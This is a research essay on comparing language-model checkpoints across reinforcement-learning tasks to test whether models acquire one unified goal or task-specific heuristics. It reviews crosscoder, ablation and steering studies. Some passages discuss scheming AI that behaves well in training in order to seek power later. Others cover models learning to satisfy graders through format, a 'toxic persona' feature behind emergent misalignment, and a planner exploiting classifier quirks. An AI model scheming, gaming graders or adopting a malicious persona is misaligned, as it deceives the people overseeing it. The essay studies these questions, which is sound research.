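# Designing experiments that compare model checkpoints across reinforcement-learning tasks to test for unified goals

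## What is in dispute, and what would each view expect to find inside a trained model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring what the model does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, often on a mix of tasks such as mathematics, programming and searching the web. The resulting model often behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. It plans, checks its work, and tries again when a first attempt fails. Researchers disagree about what produces this behaviour. The model may have one goal that it carries from task to task, or it may have learned many heuristics, rules of thumb that apply in particular situations, each of which earned reward on some of the tasks.

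A model with a single goal and a model with a collection of heuristics can look identical on the training tasks, because both earn high scores there. In unfamiliar situations, a single goal would push the model in one coherent direction, while heuristics would more likely fail in inconsistent ways. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents, and they distrust behaviour alone as evidence. An agent can pursue a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and an agent with an unwanted goal can behave well for as long as that serves the goal. In their own experiment, the open model GPT-OSS-20B moved through small grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the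 door but left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The model may have a "collect keys" heuristic, or it may have one goal and a poor grasp of the maze, and its moves alone don't show which.

One proposed test compares copies of the model saved before and after RL. Researchers measure which internal features changed on each task and check whether the same ones changed on all of them. Little overlap would seem to point to many heuristics. Heavy overlap would be consistent with one goal, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems, because several other things would produce the same overlap.

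### Goals as causes or as summaries

The terms of the dispute come from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It challenges the counting argument for scheming. A model schemes when it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The counting argument is that a huge variety of goals would lead a model to scheme, and so to score well, while only a few specific goals would lead it to score well honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same style of counting would prove that neural networks never generalise, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed on it. Because networks do generalise, there must be something wrong with the counting.

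Belrose and Pope then ask what justifies counting goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that spreading probability evenly over possibilities makes sense only for variables that explain the others. If so, counting goals is legitimate only where goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope use the term goal realism for the assumption that an AI's goals are real internal causes of its behaviour. They hold the opposite view, goal reductionism, on which talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour and the model has learned "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics". On this view, the behaviour comes first, and observers (perhaps including the AI itself) attribute a goal to it afterwards.

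Goal realism suggests that a model has a "goal slot", which holds what the model is to achieve, and a separate "goal-achieving engine", which supplies the knowledge, planning and skill. If the contents of the slot change, the same engine pursues the new goal. Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* the essay mainly argues against, described this picture in these terms without endorsing it.

Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to build this, because goal slots are inefficient. A network trained as a whole for one task generally beats one assembled from separately trained, reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully flexible engine must keep information that is useless for the current goal, in case another goal needs it, and must forgo the shortcuts that a particular task's structure allows. They apply the same argument to RL, which they regard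 as a generalised form of imitation that copies well-rewarded sequences of actions and avoids poorly rewarded ones. On their view, one predicts a model's goals by studying the behaviour illustrated in its training.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with both the premise and the conclusion. He objects that training a system as a whole need not leave it unmodular, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they came out very modular. His larger reply, in the discussion under the essay, is about compression and returns to an argument from his earlier *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it. He argues that training favours compact solutions because they pin down fewer parameters. The other parameters are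 free to vary, so more settings of the network implement the solution and training is likelier to hit on one. A model that faces varied tasks could store a recipe for each, but storing one search procedure and giving it each task's goal takes less room. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind (a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route to Sacramento), so a procedure that accepts any start and end point gets reused even within a single task.

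In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov called the compactness argument wrong for current machine learning because the usual training methods favour small weights, not short descriptions. He argued that if large models were as compressible as the argument implies, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in 2022 he saw only about a twofold reduction before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly the same thing, and the exchange ended there. Wentworth has said, with low confidence, that he doubts internal general-purpose search is the compact option in current architectures. He also thinks the reductionist picture is probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans.

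Even if the compression argument is right, it favours a shared planner whose goal changes with the task. It counts against Belrose and Pope's claim about efficiency and gives a reason to expect common machinery across tasks. But it doesn't make a unified goal any likelier than a versatile planner that takes its goals from the prompt.

Carlsmith thinks the choice between slot and heuristics is too stark. The section of his report titled *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* calls a model clean if its cognition separates into a goal and an engine, and messy if its goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, where goals are hard to tell from beliefs or skills. He treats this as a spectrum and puts humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a new task, which takes something like a reusable engine, but they also grab a cookie when passing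 the jar without having decided to. Pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to be quick in a narrow range of environments favours rules of thumb, as with a bond trader whose instincts work better than slow calculation but would misfire in cryptocurrency.

Carlsmith argues that messiness is compatible with worries about AI seeking power, since humans are messy and seek power. A result that rules out a clean goal slot therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. He also argues that values and abilities mix in a messy mind. He imagines a soft-hearted animal advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity. The advocate would probably do the work worse than an equally able colleague who enjoys it, because he would be horrified and distracted. An experimenter who tries to remove only a messy model's goal may find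 that this removes skills too.

### The parts of the experiment

The RL in question mostly relies on automatic grading. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model receives a question $q$ with a known answer $y$, writes an output $o$ containing its reasoning, and encloses its final answer in a box. A program extracts the contents of the box and compares them with $y$. The reward $R$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the expected reward:

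$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim \mathcal{D},\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(o,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training questions and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which gives each possible output a probability. In practice the model makes several attempts at a question, and the update makes the steps of the better attempts more probable. The reward doesn't directly measure the model's goals or the quality of its reasoning. Anything that gets the right answer into the box more often raises the expected reward, including learning to use the box.

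A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and the base model is the checkpoint from which a training run starts. Comparing checkpoints weight by weight would yield millions or billions of small differences with no obvious meaning, so researchers instead compare activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a vector of activations called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and each layer reads from it and adds to it.

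Single entries in a residual stream vector rarely mean much, so researchers train a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a latent, or feature. Ideally, a latent matches one concept, such as "an error in computer code", and is active only where that concept is present, but many latents match nothing that a person can name.

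If two dictionaries are trained separately on two checkpoints, latent 2,026 in one has no connection with latent 2,026 in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) addresses this problem by introducing the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several sets of activations at once. Each latent has one firing strength at a given token but a separate direction for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations by adding up that model's directions, scaled by the firing strengths. The length of a direction, known as the decoder norm, indicates how much that model uses the latent. A latent with a long direction in the later checkpoint and a near-zero one in the base model may be something that training added.

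Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found between four and five thousand latents specific to each, out of a million. The two models differ by all kinds of fine-tuning, so the count doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, using two small open models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. They expressed each latent's decoder norm as a share, from 0 if only the base model uses the latent to 1 if only the trained model does, and most latents were near one half. RL seems to work largely with existing latents, so a useful checkpoint diff (the measured change in latents between two checkpoints) has to include changes in when and how strongly those latents fire, as well as any new latents. Decoder norms can also mislead, since some training methods make a shared latent look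 exclusive to one model.

A diff on its own shows only a correlation, so researchers intervene to find out whether a latent influences behaviour. Ablation removes the latent's contribution from the residual stream, or replaces it with a reference value, and measures the effect. Steering adds a chosen direction while the model runs. Shi and colleagues did versions of both. Disabling a small set of latents in the RL model made it generalise markedly worse, and amplifying them in the base model made it generalise better. Removing almost anything may damage a model, so damage from an ablation means little without a matched random control, which is the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen latents with matching size and firing rate.

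### Four things RL could have changed

Suppose the same latents change during training on mathematics, programming and web research, by more than chance or extra training alone would explain. These "shared latents" could be any of the four things described below. This four-way division is a proposal for this kind of experiment, and a real model could easily mix the four.

On the unified-goal view (A), the model has one internal representation of what it is trying to achieve and uses it on every task. The goal might be "get the grader to accept the answer" or "do what the user asked". RL on automatically graded tasks would reward either, and both would lead to the same answer on nearly every training question.

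*Task-specific heuristics (B).* The model has learned separate tricks, each useful on some tasks, so the imagined overlap should mostly be absent. An extreme case is recall of a particular benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark after RL with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute over such results. Shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) interprets the gain from random rewards as RL activating memorised shortcuts. *Checking the Checkers* considers the matter open and lists two rival explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm amplifies the model's habit of reasoning in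 code, or the model is simply strong. If the memorisation explanation is right, RL has taught the model nothing that another task could share.

*Shared means (C).* On this view, RL has strengthened abilities that serve many ends: planning, checking an intermediate result, backtracking, using a search tool. The evidence for this is fairly good. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training by steering a base model as it wrote. Wherever the base model's next token differed from the trained model's choice, a classifier taken from the trained model picked one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and they steered the base model towards that step. For four models trained purely by RL, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained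 model while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, it recovered 11%. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has.

They call this sense of timing "heuristics", but they mean something general that coordinates reasoning steps across a whole solution, so their result supports shared means, not task-specific heuristics. All three of their test sets are mathematics, though, so we can only guess that the same timing serves programming or research. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) lays out both sides of the debate over whether RL only elicits old abilities and takes the opposing view, that RL builds new ones by perfecting small solvable steps and chaining them into solutions absent from the base model. Both sides describe the product of RL as an ability, but their dispute affects where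 to look in a checkpoint diff, since old abilities would appear as old latents firing at new moments, while new abilities might bring new latents.

*A shared surface (D).* RL has taught the model a format or manner that the tasks have in common. The effect on scores can be large. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a jump on MATH-500 after training on a different task, and traces part of it to format. The base model had scored only 0.13, largely because it did not put its answers where the grader looked. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model already formatted its answers correctly, and RL raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88. That smaller gain is the better estimate of how much the reasoning improved. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the apparent RL gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely brought it up to the score it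 had reached before RL when tested without the official chat template. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, the model improved on the same questions from a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that RL had standardised how the model lays out a solution, among other things.

A model may also show the same persona across tasks, which is a deeper similarity than shared surface features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models at OpenAI that became broadly malicious after narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code. They compared internal features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The broad misbehaviour also appeared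 after RL on reasoning models. Comparing checkpoints across tasks would readily reveal a feature like this, but would not settle whether it represents a goal. A malicious character might want the same outcome everywhere, which would make the persona close to a unified goal, or it might only sound and act malicious in whatever way each prompt invites.

### What each explanation predicts

The following table, again a proposal, lists what a researcher should expect under each explanation. "Changing the content" means editing what the shared latents represent, for example by swapping one target for another, rather than deleting them. A held-out task is one that was not used in the model's RL training.

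| Explanation | Overlap between tasks | Ablating the shared latents | Changing their content | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Unified goal | High, even between tasks that differ in method and format | The model stops pursuing the outcome on every task; its skills remain usable for other ends | Behaviour turns towards the new target on every task, with competence intact | The same latents fire and guide behaviour, even where instructions point elsewhere |
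| B. Task-specific heuristics | Little beyond what control runs produce | Few such latents to remove; removing one task's latents hurts mainly that task | No common effect; one task changes or breaks | Gains only where the new task resembles an old one |
| C. Shared means | High between tasks that need the same ability | Performance falls wherever the ability is needed, whatever the end | The model works differently towards the same end | Gains wherever the ability helps, including for opposite ends |
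| D. Shared surface | High between tasks with the same format or manner | Form or tone breaks down; the substance of answers largely survives a grader that ignores format | Layout, style or character changes | Format gains vanish under a new answer format; a persona persists across formats |

The overlap column has "high" in three rows out of four. Some invented numbers make the consequence plain. Give each explanation a starting probability of 25%. Say that heavy overlap has a 90% chance of appearing under a unified goal, under shared means and under a shared surface, and a 20% chance under task-specific heuristics. If heavy overlap appears, Bayes' rule gives

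$$P(A \mid \text{overlap}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)} \approx 0.31$$

Observing overlap lowers the probability of task-specific heuristics from 25% to about 7% and raises the probabilities of a unified goal, shared means and shared surface from 25% to 31% each. More overlap of the same kind will never distinguish between these three explanations. The equal starting probabilities are arbitrary, but whatever values one picks, the ratio between a unified goal and shared means will not change as long as both predict overlap equally well.

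Finding no overlap would be more informative about goals. With the same numbers, the probability of a unified goal falls to 9% and that of task-specific heuristics rises to 73%, assuming the measurement was sensitive enough to detect a common latent if one existed. To raise the probability of a unified goal much, the experiment needs an outcome that is unlikely under the rival views, and the best candidate is the content change. Suppose the chance that editing the shared latents redirects behaviour competently on every task is 70% under a unified goal, 10% under shared means or surface, and 5% under task-specific heuristics. Seeing this result after heavy overlap would raise the probability of a unified goal from 31% to about 77%.

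We can apply the table to the result from Shi and colleagues. For each task, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, scored latents by how much more strongly they activated in the RL model on those questions, and kept only latents that passed a threshold on every task. They describe these latents as a compact, "task-agnostic" set and do not call it a goal. The evidence does not justify calling it one, because a latent for careful checking would pass their filter, and so would a latent for finishing with an answer in the expected form. Their interventions show that the set matters for performance, but both a goal realist and someone who thinks that RL taught the model to check its work would expect that.

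The row for a unified goal also assumes that the model's goal is fairly separate from its skills. If Carlsmith's messy picture is right, ablating the goal would also remove some skill, and changing the goal's content would redirect behaviour clumsily. The results would then look like a mix of those expected from a unified goal and from shared means. That mix might describe the model correctly, so an experimenter should not assume that the measurement failed.

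### How much of the dispute a positive result would settle

The best experimental result a goal realist could hope for is one representation of an objective, present on every task and traceable to RL. That would not by itself refute Belrose and Pope, who argue that even an explicit inner objective need not govern behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes $N$ operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to end in a malpractice suit. The system contains an objective and searches for plans that score well on it, but its behaviour depends as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If $N$ is enormous, they expect plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than plans that use blackmail or hacking to reduce lawsuits.

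The content change can partly test this argument, since it measures how far a representation governs behaviour. If editing one representation redirected a model on twenty unlike tasks, it would be hard to maintain that the representation was idle, or that the model was only a collection of context-triggered heuristics. Belrose and Pope could still say that the control holds across the situations tested but fails outside them, where scheming would have to happen. They also argue in a footnote that an agent's goal cannot change without some change in its behaviour in some possible scenario, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than the goal. A reductionist of that sort can redescribe any successful edit as a change in a behavioural pattern. No experiment on checkpoints will change their mind, because their position is a claim about which description is fundamental.

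Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. Part of their argument is that the same behaviour fits both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, "get the grader to accept the answer" and "give a correct answer" fit the same behaviour wherever the grader is right. The experiment can still be informative, but researchers have to name the candidate goals beforehand and include tasks on which those goals would lead to different actions.

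A negative result would not refute goal realism, because a model might have a real, causally effective goal on every task but a different one each time. Wentworth's retargetable search would work this way if the prompt supplied the target. The experiment would correctly find no unified goal in such a model.

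## What have the closest existing experiments found?

Two studies from 2026 come close to the proposed test, though neither group was looking for goals. Shi and colleagues found a small set of latents that seemed to help an RL-trained model on every test they gave it. By contrast, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues found that RL mostly changed how a model laid out its answers. Both groups used small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and applied RL only to mathematics, so their results don't show whether RL on mathematics and RL on, say, programming change the same latents.

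### Latents that matter on every test

Shi and colleagues trained two copies of each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RL, using a reward for a correct final answer. They trained the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, here correct worked solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B-Instruct. They also set the learning rate, which scales each weight update, fifty times higher for SFT, and bigger updates could change more latents whatever the type of training. Their claim that any difference between the copies is due to the type of training alone is therefore slightly too strong.

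RL raised the 4B model's score on MATH-500 from 26.0% to 77.0%. Shi and colleagues checked what carried over to five multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: OpenBookQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and HeadQA (medical exams). Most gains were small. The 4B model improved by 30 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 11 on SciQ, but by less than 4 on each of the others. The 7B model improved by 0.6 to 4.4 points on four tests and lost 1.5 on CommonsenseQA. SFT lowered the 7B model's CommonsenseQA score far more, from 77.6% to 30.1%.

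To compare the copies internally, Shi and colleagues extended the crosscoder to three models. At each token, the encoder takes the residual-stream vector from the middle layer of the original model ($O$), the SFT copy ($S$) and the RL copy ($R$), multiplies each by its own weights, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in \{O,S,R\}} W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{(i)}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

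Each latent $k$ now has three decoder directions, and the model attribution score is each model's share of their total length:

$$\mathrm{MAS}_m(k) = \frac{\lVert W^{(m)}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}{\sum_{i \in \{O,S,R\}} \lVert W^{(i)}_{\text{dec},k}\rVert_1}$$

A latent that all three models use equally scores one third for each model. Many latents scored high for the SFT copy, but far fewer did for the RL copy.

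The search for shared latents used the questions in each test that RL had turned from wrong to right, which Shi and colleagues call "generalization-critical samples" ($\mathcal{G}$ below). They scored each latent by its average rise in firing strength at the final token:

$$\text{Score}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{G}}\big[f^{(RL)}_k(x) - f^{(Base)}_k(x)\big]$$

For each test, they kept every latent that reached at least 20% of the highest score. The sets for different tests overlapped heavily, in some cases by more than 80%. Fifty latents in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model met the threshold on all five tests.

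Shi and colleagues then set these latents to zero in the RL copy and, separately, to a high fixed value (3.0) in the original model. They repeated both interventions on two tests they had not used to choose the latents, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (physical common sense). The table gives the changes in percentage points, all measured on generalization-critical samples.

| Test | Zeroed in RL copy, 4B | Zeroed in RL copy, 7B | Amplified in original, 4B | Amplified in original, 7B |
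|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (new) | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (new) | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Every number has the predicted sign. Shi and colleagues conclude that the latents implement a general-purpose mechanism for generalisation rather than a collection of task-specific heuristics. If they are right, this counts against the heuristics view, at least for these models. But the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations for the overlap or for the intervention results.

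### Other reasons for the overlap

All seven tests use multiple-choice questions. They differ in subject, but a model could improve on all of them by getting better at the format. Scores like these depend heavily on format. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) explains that some evaluators show the model all the options together, while others score each option separately without showing the alternatives. Switching to showing all the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 64% to 93% on ARC-Challenge and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, with no change in the model's knowledge of science.

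The 4B model's result on CommonsenseQA looks like a case of this. Before RL it scored 20.1%, the level of guessing on five-option questions. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which looks for formats that suit each model, lists a score of about 59% for a 0.6B Qwen3 base model. The 4B model could very probably already have answered many of the questions, but not in the form the test required. RL raised its score to 50.5%, still below the smaller model's. This gain, by far the largest outside mathematics, may therefore come mostly from handling the format better, the explanation that the previous section called a shared surface.

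Shi and colleagues made this worse by reading activations only at the last token of each question. They ran their tests with lm-evaluation-harness, whose introductory guide, *Your First Task*, builds multiple-choice prompts that end with "Answer:". If most of their tests followed that pattern, they were comparing the same token in nearly the same surroundings each time. Latents for "a short answer comes next" would fire there whatever the question's subject.

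The scoring formula could also create overlap by itself. During training, the crosscoder adds up contributions from all the models to compute how strongly a latent fires. To compute the scores, Shi and colleagues fed in one model at a time, through that model's own encoder weights. A latent with larger encoder weights for the RL copy than for the original can therefore get a high score on every test, even if the two models' activations are identical.

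Computing the same scores on questions that both models got right would be an easy check for both problems. If the same 50 latents scored highest, they would have no special connection with the questions that RL had fixed. The SFT copy offers another check, since it too must have got some questions right that the original got wrong. The SFT copy generalised badly, so heavy overlap on those questions would show that a model can have such overlap without generalising well. Shi and colleagues report neither comparison, nor how much overlap to expect by chance.

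### The ceiling and the floor

A more basic problem with the interventions is that, by construction, the RL copy answers every generalization-critical question correctly and the original model answers every one incorrectly. PIQA has two options per question, so any disturbance that changes a model's answers will lower the RL copy's accuracy from 100% and raise the original model's from 0%.

Suppose a test has four options per question, and an intervention unrelated to generalisation makes a model switch to a random other option on 40% of questions. On the selected questions, which the RL copy got right and the original model got wrong, the RL copy loses 40 points. The original model gains about 13, because one switch in three lands on the correct answer. Those results would look like a successful ablation and a successful amplification. On an ordinary set of questions where a model starts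 at 50%, the same intervention would turn 20% of the answers from right to wrong and about 7% from wrong to right, a net loss of 13 points. The obvious remedy is to report scores on the whole test, where random disturbance would lower both models' scores, but amplifying latents that really support generalisation should still raise the original model's.

Random switching doesn't explain all the results in the table. Even if the model changed every answer, random switching could raise the original model's score by at most 33 points on a four-option test and 25 on CommonsenseQA. Five of the fourteen gains exceed those limits, most clearly the 55.6 points on SciQ, so the amplification results are better evidence than the ablation results. But the switches need not be random. Many of these questions are probably near-ties, where the correct option was the original model's second choice and a small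 change from RL made it the first. A change in almost any direction would then often produce the right answer. The selection also includes only questions that RL newly got right, although on CommonsenseQA the 7B model got more questions newly wrong than newly right.

A matched random control would help settle this, but the paper and its appendices don't include one. They also don't give the number of generalization-critical samples, so readers can't calculate error bars. If a set contained ten questions, a 20-point fall would amount to two questions.

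Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran this kind of control on a closely related case, Qwen3-4B before and after RL on mathematics. They picked latents that the crosscoder attributed mainly to the RL model. The same latents reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from different random seeds, so they were not artifacts of a single training run. But in a paired comparison with a sample size of 100, ablating them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a magnitude-matched random control. This doesn't refute Shi and colleagues, who chose latents by firing strength rather than decoder norm, and a sample of 100 could miss a modest effect. It does show that latents can appear to come from RL and be reproducible without having a measurable effect on the task.

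### Do RL's latents really keep changing?

Shi and colleagues also tracked changes during training. They saved five checkpoints per run and trained a separate crosscoder on each one, paired with the original model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 latents most specific to the trained model, then compared the lists. The SFT lists overlapped a good deal from one checkpoint to the next, while the RL lists had almost nothing in common until late in training. Shi and colleagues infer that SFT fixes its latents early while RL keeps reorganising them. They found the same pattern in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

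This comparison runs into the problem that separately trained dictionaries can number the same feature differently, which Shi and colleagues give as a reason for their three-model crosscoder. The five crosscoders in each run are also trained separately, and the paper doesn't describe matching latents between them. The numbering can't be completely arbitrary, or the SFT lists would not overlap either. Perhaps all the crosscoders started from the same random weights and stayed roughly aligned.

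Even so, the contrast between RL and SFT could come from how the latents are ranked. RL produces few latents that are strongly specific to the trained model, so its top 50 are drawn from many with nearly equal scores, and small random differences in crosscoder training could change the whole list. SFT produces many latents with extreme scores, which would stay near the top despite such differences. The result fits both constant reorganisation under RL and RL changing very little.

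### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du and colleagues avoided the numbering problem. They pooled activations from the original model and all its RL checkpoints, trained one sparse dictionary on the pool, and froze it, so that latent 4,974 refers to the same direction at every stage. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions before this RL began. They saved 13 checkpoints, one every 50 steps from 0 to 600. The dictionary has 12,288 latents and lets 32 of them fire at a time. For each latent $f$ they computed the drift, which is the change in its average activation $\bar a_f$ between the start and the last checkpoint $T$:

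$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

Most of the change was in about ten latents. The ones RL strengthened fired on arithmetic operators, on the marks that open and close mathematical notation, and on breaks between paragraphs or steps. The ones it weakened fired on connecting phrases and on the things and units mentioned in the problem. Du and colleagues found the same formatting pattern in RL-trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The pattern also appeared when they selected latents by how closely their activation followed the training reward, but this is a weak check because, with so few checkpoints, any two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate.

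The measurement may be biased towards formatting. Du and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, and at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the model is mostly choosing the next token. Plans for how to begin an answer should be prominent there. They found much less drift at earlier layers, with a maximum of 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, against 0.060 at layer 27. But the scale of these numbers is unclear, because an appendix table gives drifts of 0.47 and 0.81 for a single latent in two of the runs, with no explanation of the difference. Shi and colleagues worked at the middle layer, where Du and colleagues saw the least change.

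Du and colleagues also compared training algorithms. They listed the latents that each of two algorithms had strengthened most during RL on mathematics, then divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on either. The result was 0.28, compared with 0.61 for the most weakened latents. If overlap can be as low as 0.28 between two runs on the same subject, low overlap between mathematics and programming wouldn't show that a model had learned separate heuristics.

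### Formatting or reasoning?

The reward in these runs required a correct number inside a particular wrapper, either a pair of answer tags or a box. Du and colleagues therefore graded every answer for both strict accuracy, which requires the right number in the right wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which requires only the right number. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer was correct. In one example, before RL, the model works out that the answer is 7 but gets no credit because it leaves out the wrapper. After RL, it does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags.

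Du and colleagues used the same three measures in the steering experiment. They added the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model at layer 27 and varied the steering strength.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, steered at the best dose | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After the short RL run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
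| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Steering matched the short RL run on all three measures. Random directions did not produce the same peak, and doubling the best steering strength destroyed the model's output. According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain, but that figure doesn't follow from these scores. Strict accuracy rose by 14.2 points under steering and 12.5 under RL, so steering recovered all of the gain. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 questions, and the error bars on lenient accuracy overlap so much that neither steering nor the short run clearly improved the model's mathematics.

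The conclusion depended on the choice of grader. In an earlier analysis, Du and colleagues used only the lenient grade and larger doses, and steering seemed useless or harmful. They keep that analysis in the appendix and describe it as superseded.

Formatting also accounted for most of the transfer. After RL on GSM8K, accuracy on the harder MATH-500 rose by 13 points under strict grading and 3 points under lenient grading. An experimenter with only a strict grader would have reported a skill that generalises from school arithmetic to competition problems. Formatting can't explain the gains that Shi and colleagues saw on multiple-choice tests, where the software typically compares the probabilities of the options and doesn't require a particular answer format. It may well have contributed to their much larger gains on MATH-500.

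Longer training improved the model's answers as well as their format. Du and colleagues noticed that the short run had levelled off because its learning rate was shrinking on schedule, so they restarted from that plateau and trained for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same evaluation. Strict accuracy was the same as lenient accuracy because the model almost always used the wrapper by then. The formatting came first, with about 86% of the total strengthening of latents complete within 50 steps.

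Du and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to test whether RL had taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, when it always chose its most probable next token. They then let the original model try each problem 64 times with some randomness. A single try succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, and the model solved all 29 problems within 64 tries. So RL had made solutions the model could already produce more likely, rather than adding new ones. But the test covers only 29 school-level problems and accepts any correct final number, even if the reasoning was wrong.

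A comparison with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, suggests that this conclusion may not hold for harder problems. On GSM8K, examples alone raised the original model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, which is harder, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the RL model scored 61.4%. If RL only drew out abilities that a good prompt could also draw out, the two scores should have been close on MATH-500 too.

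### Reasoning latents that can't be transplanted

Du and colleagues also looked for latents that do mathematical work. They kept those that met four conditions:

- high activation on the original model's rare correct answers
- a stronger response to hard mathematical prompts than to trivial ones
- strengthening by RL on four mathematics benchmarks
- a dominant role late in the written solution

Removing this reasoning set from the RL model cut lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. The model's working still looked orderly, but its numbers were corrupted. Removing a separate set of formatting latents changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had roughly no effect. Shi and colleagues' experiment lacks these controls, so this is much stronger evidence that the model depends on the reasoning latents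 in particular. The evidence covers only the 1.5B model, because the ablations at 3B and 7B were inconclusive.

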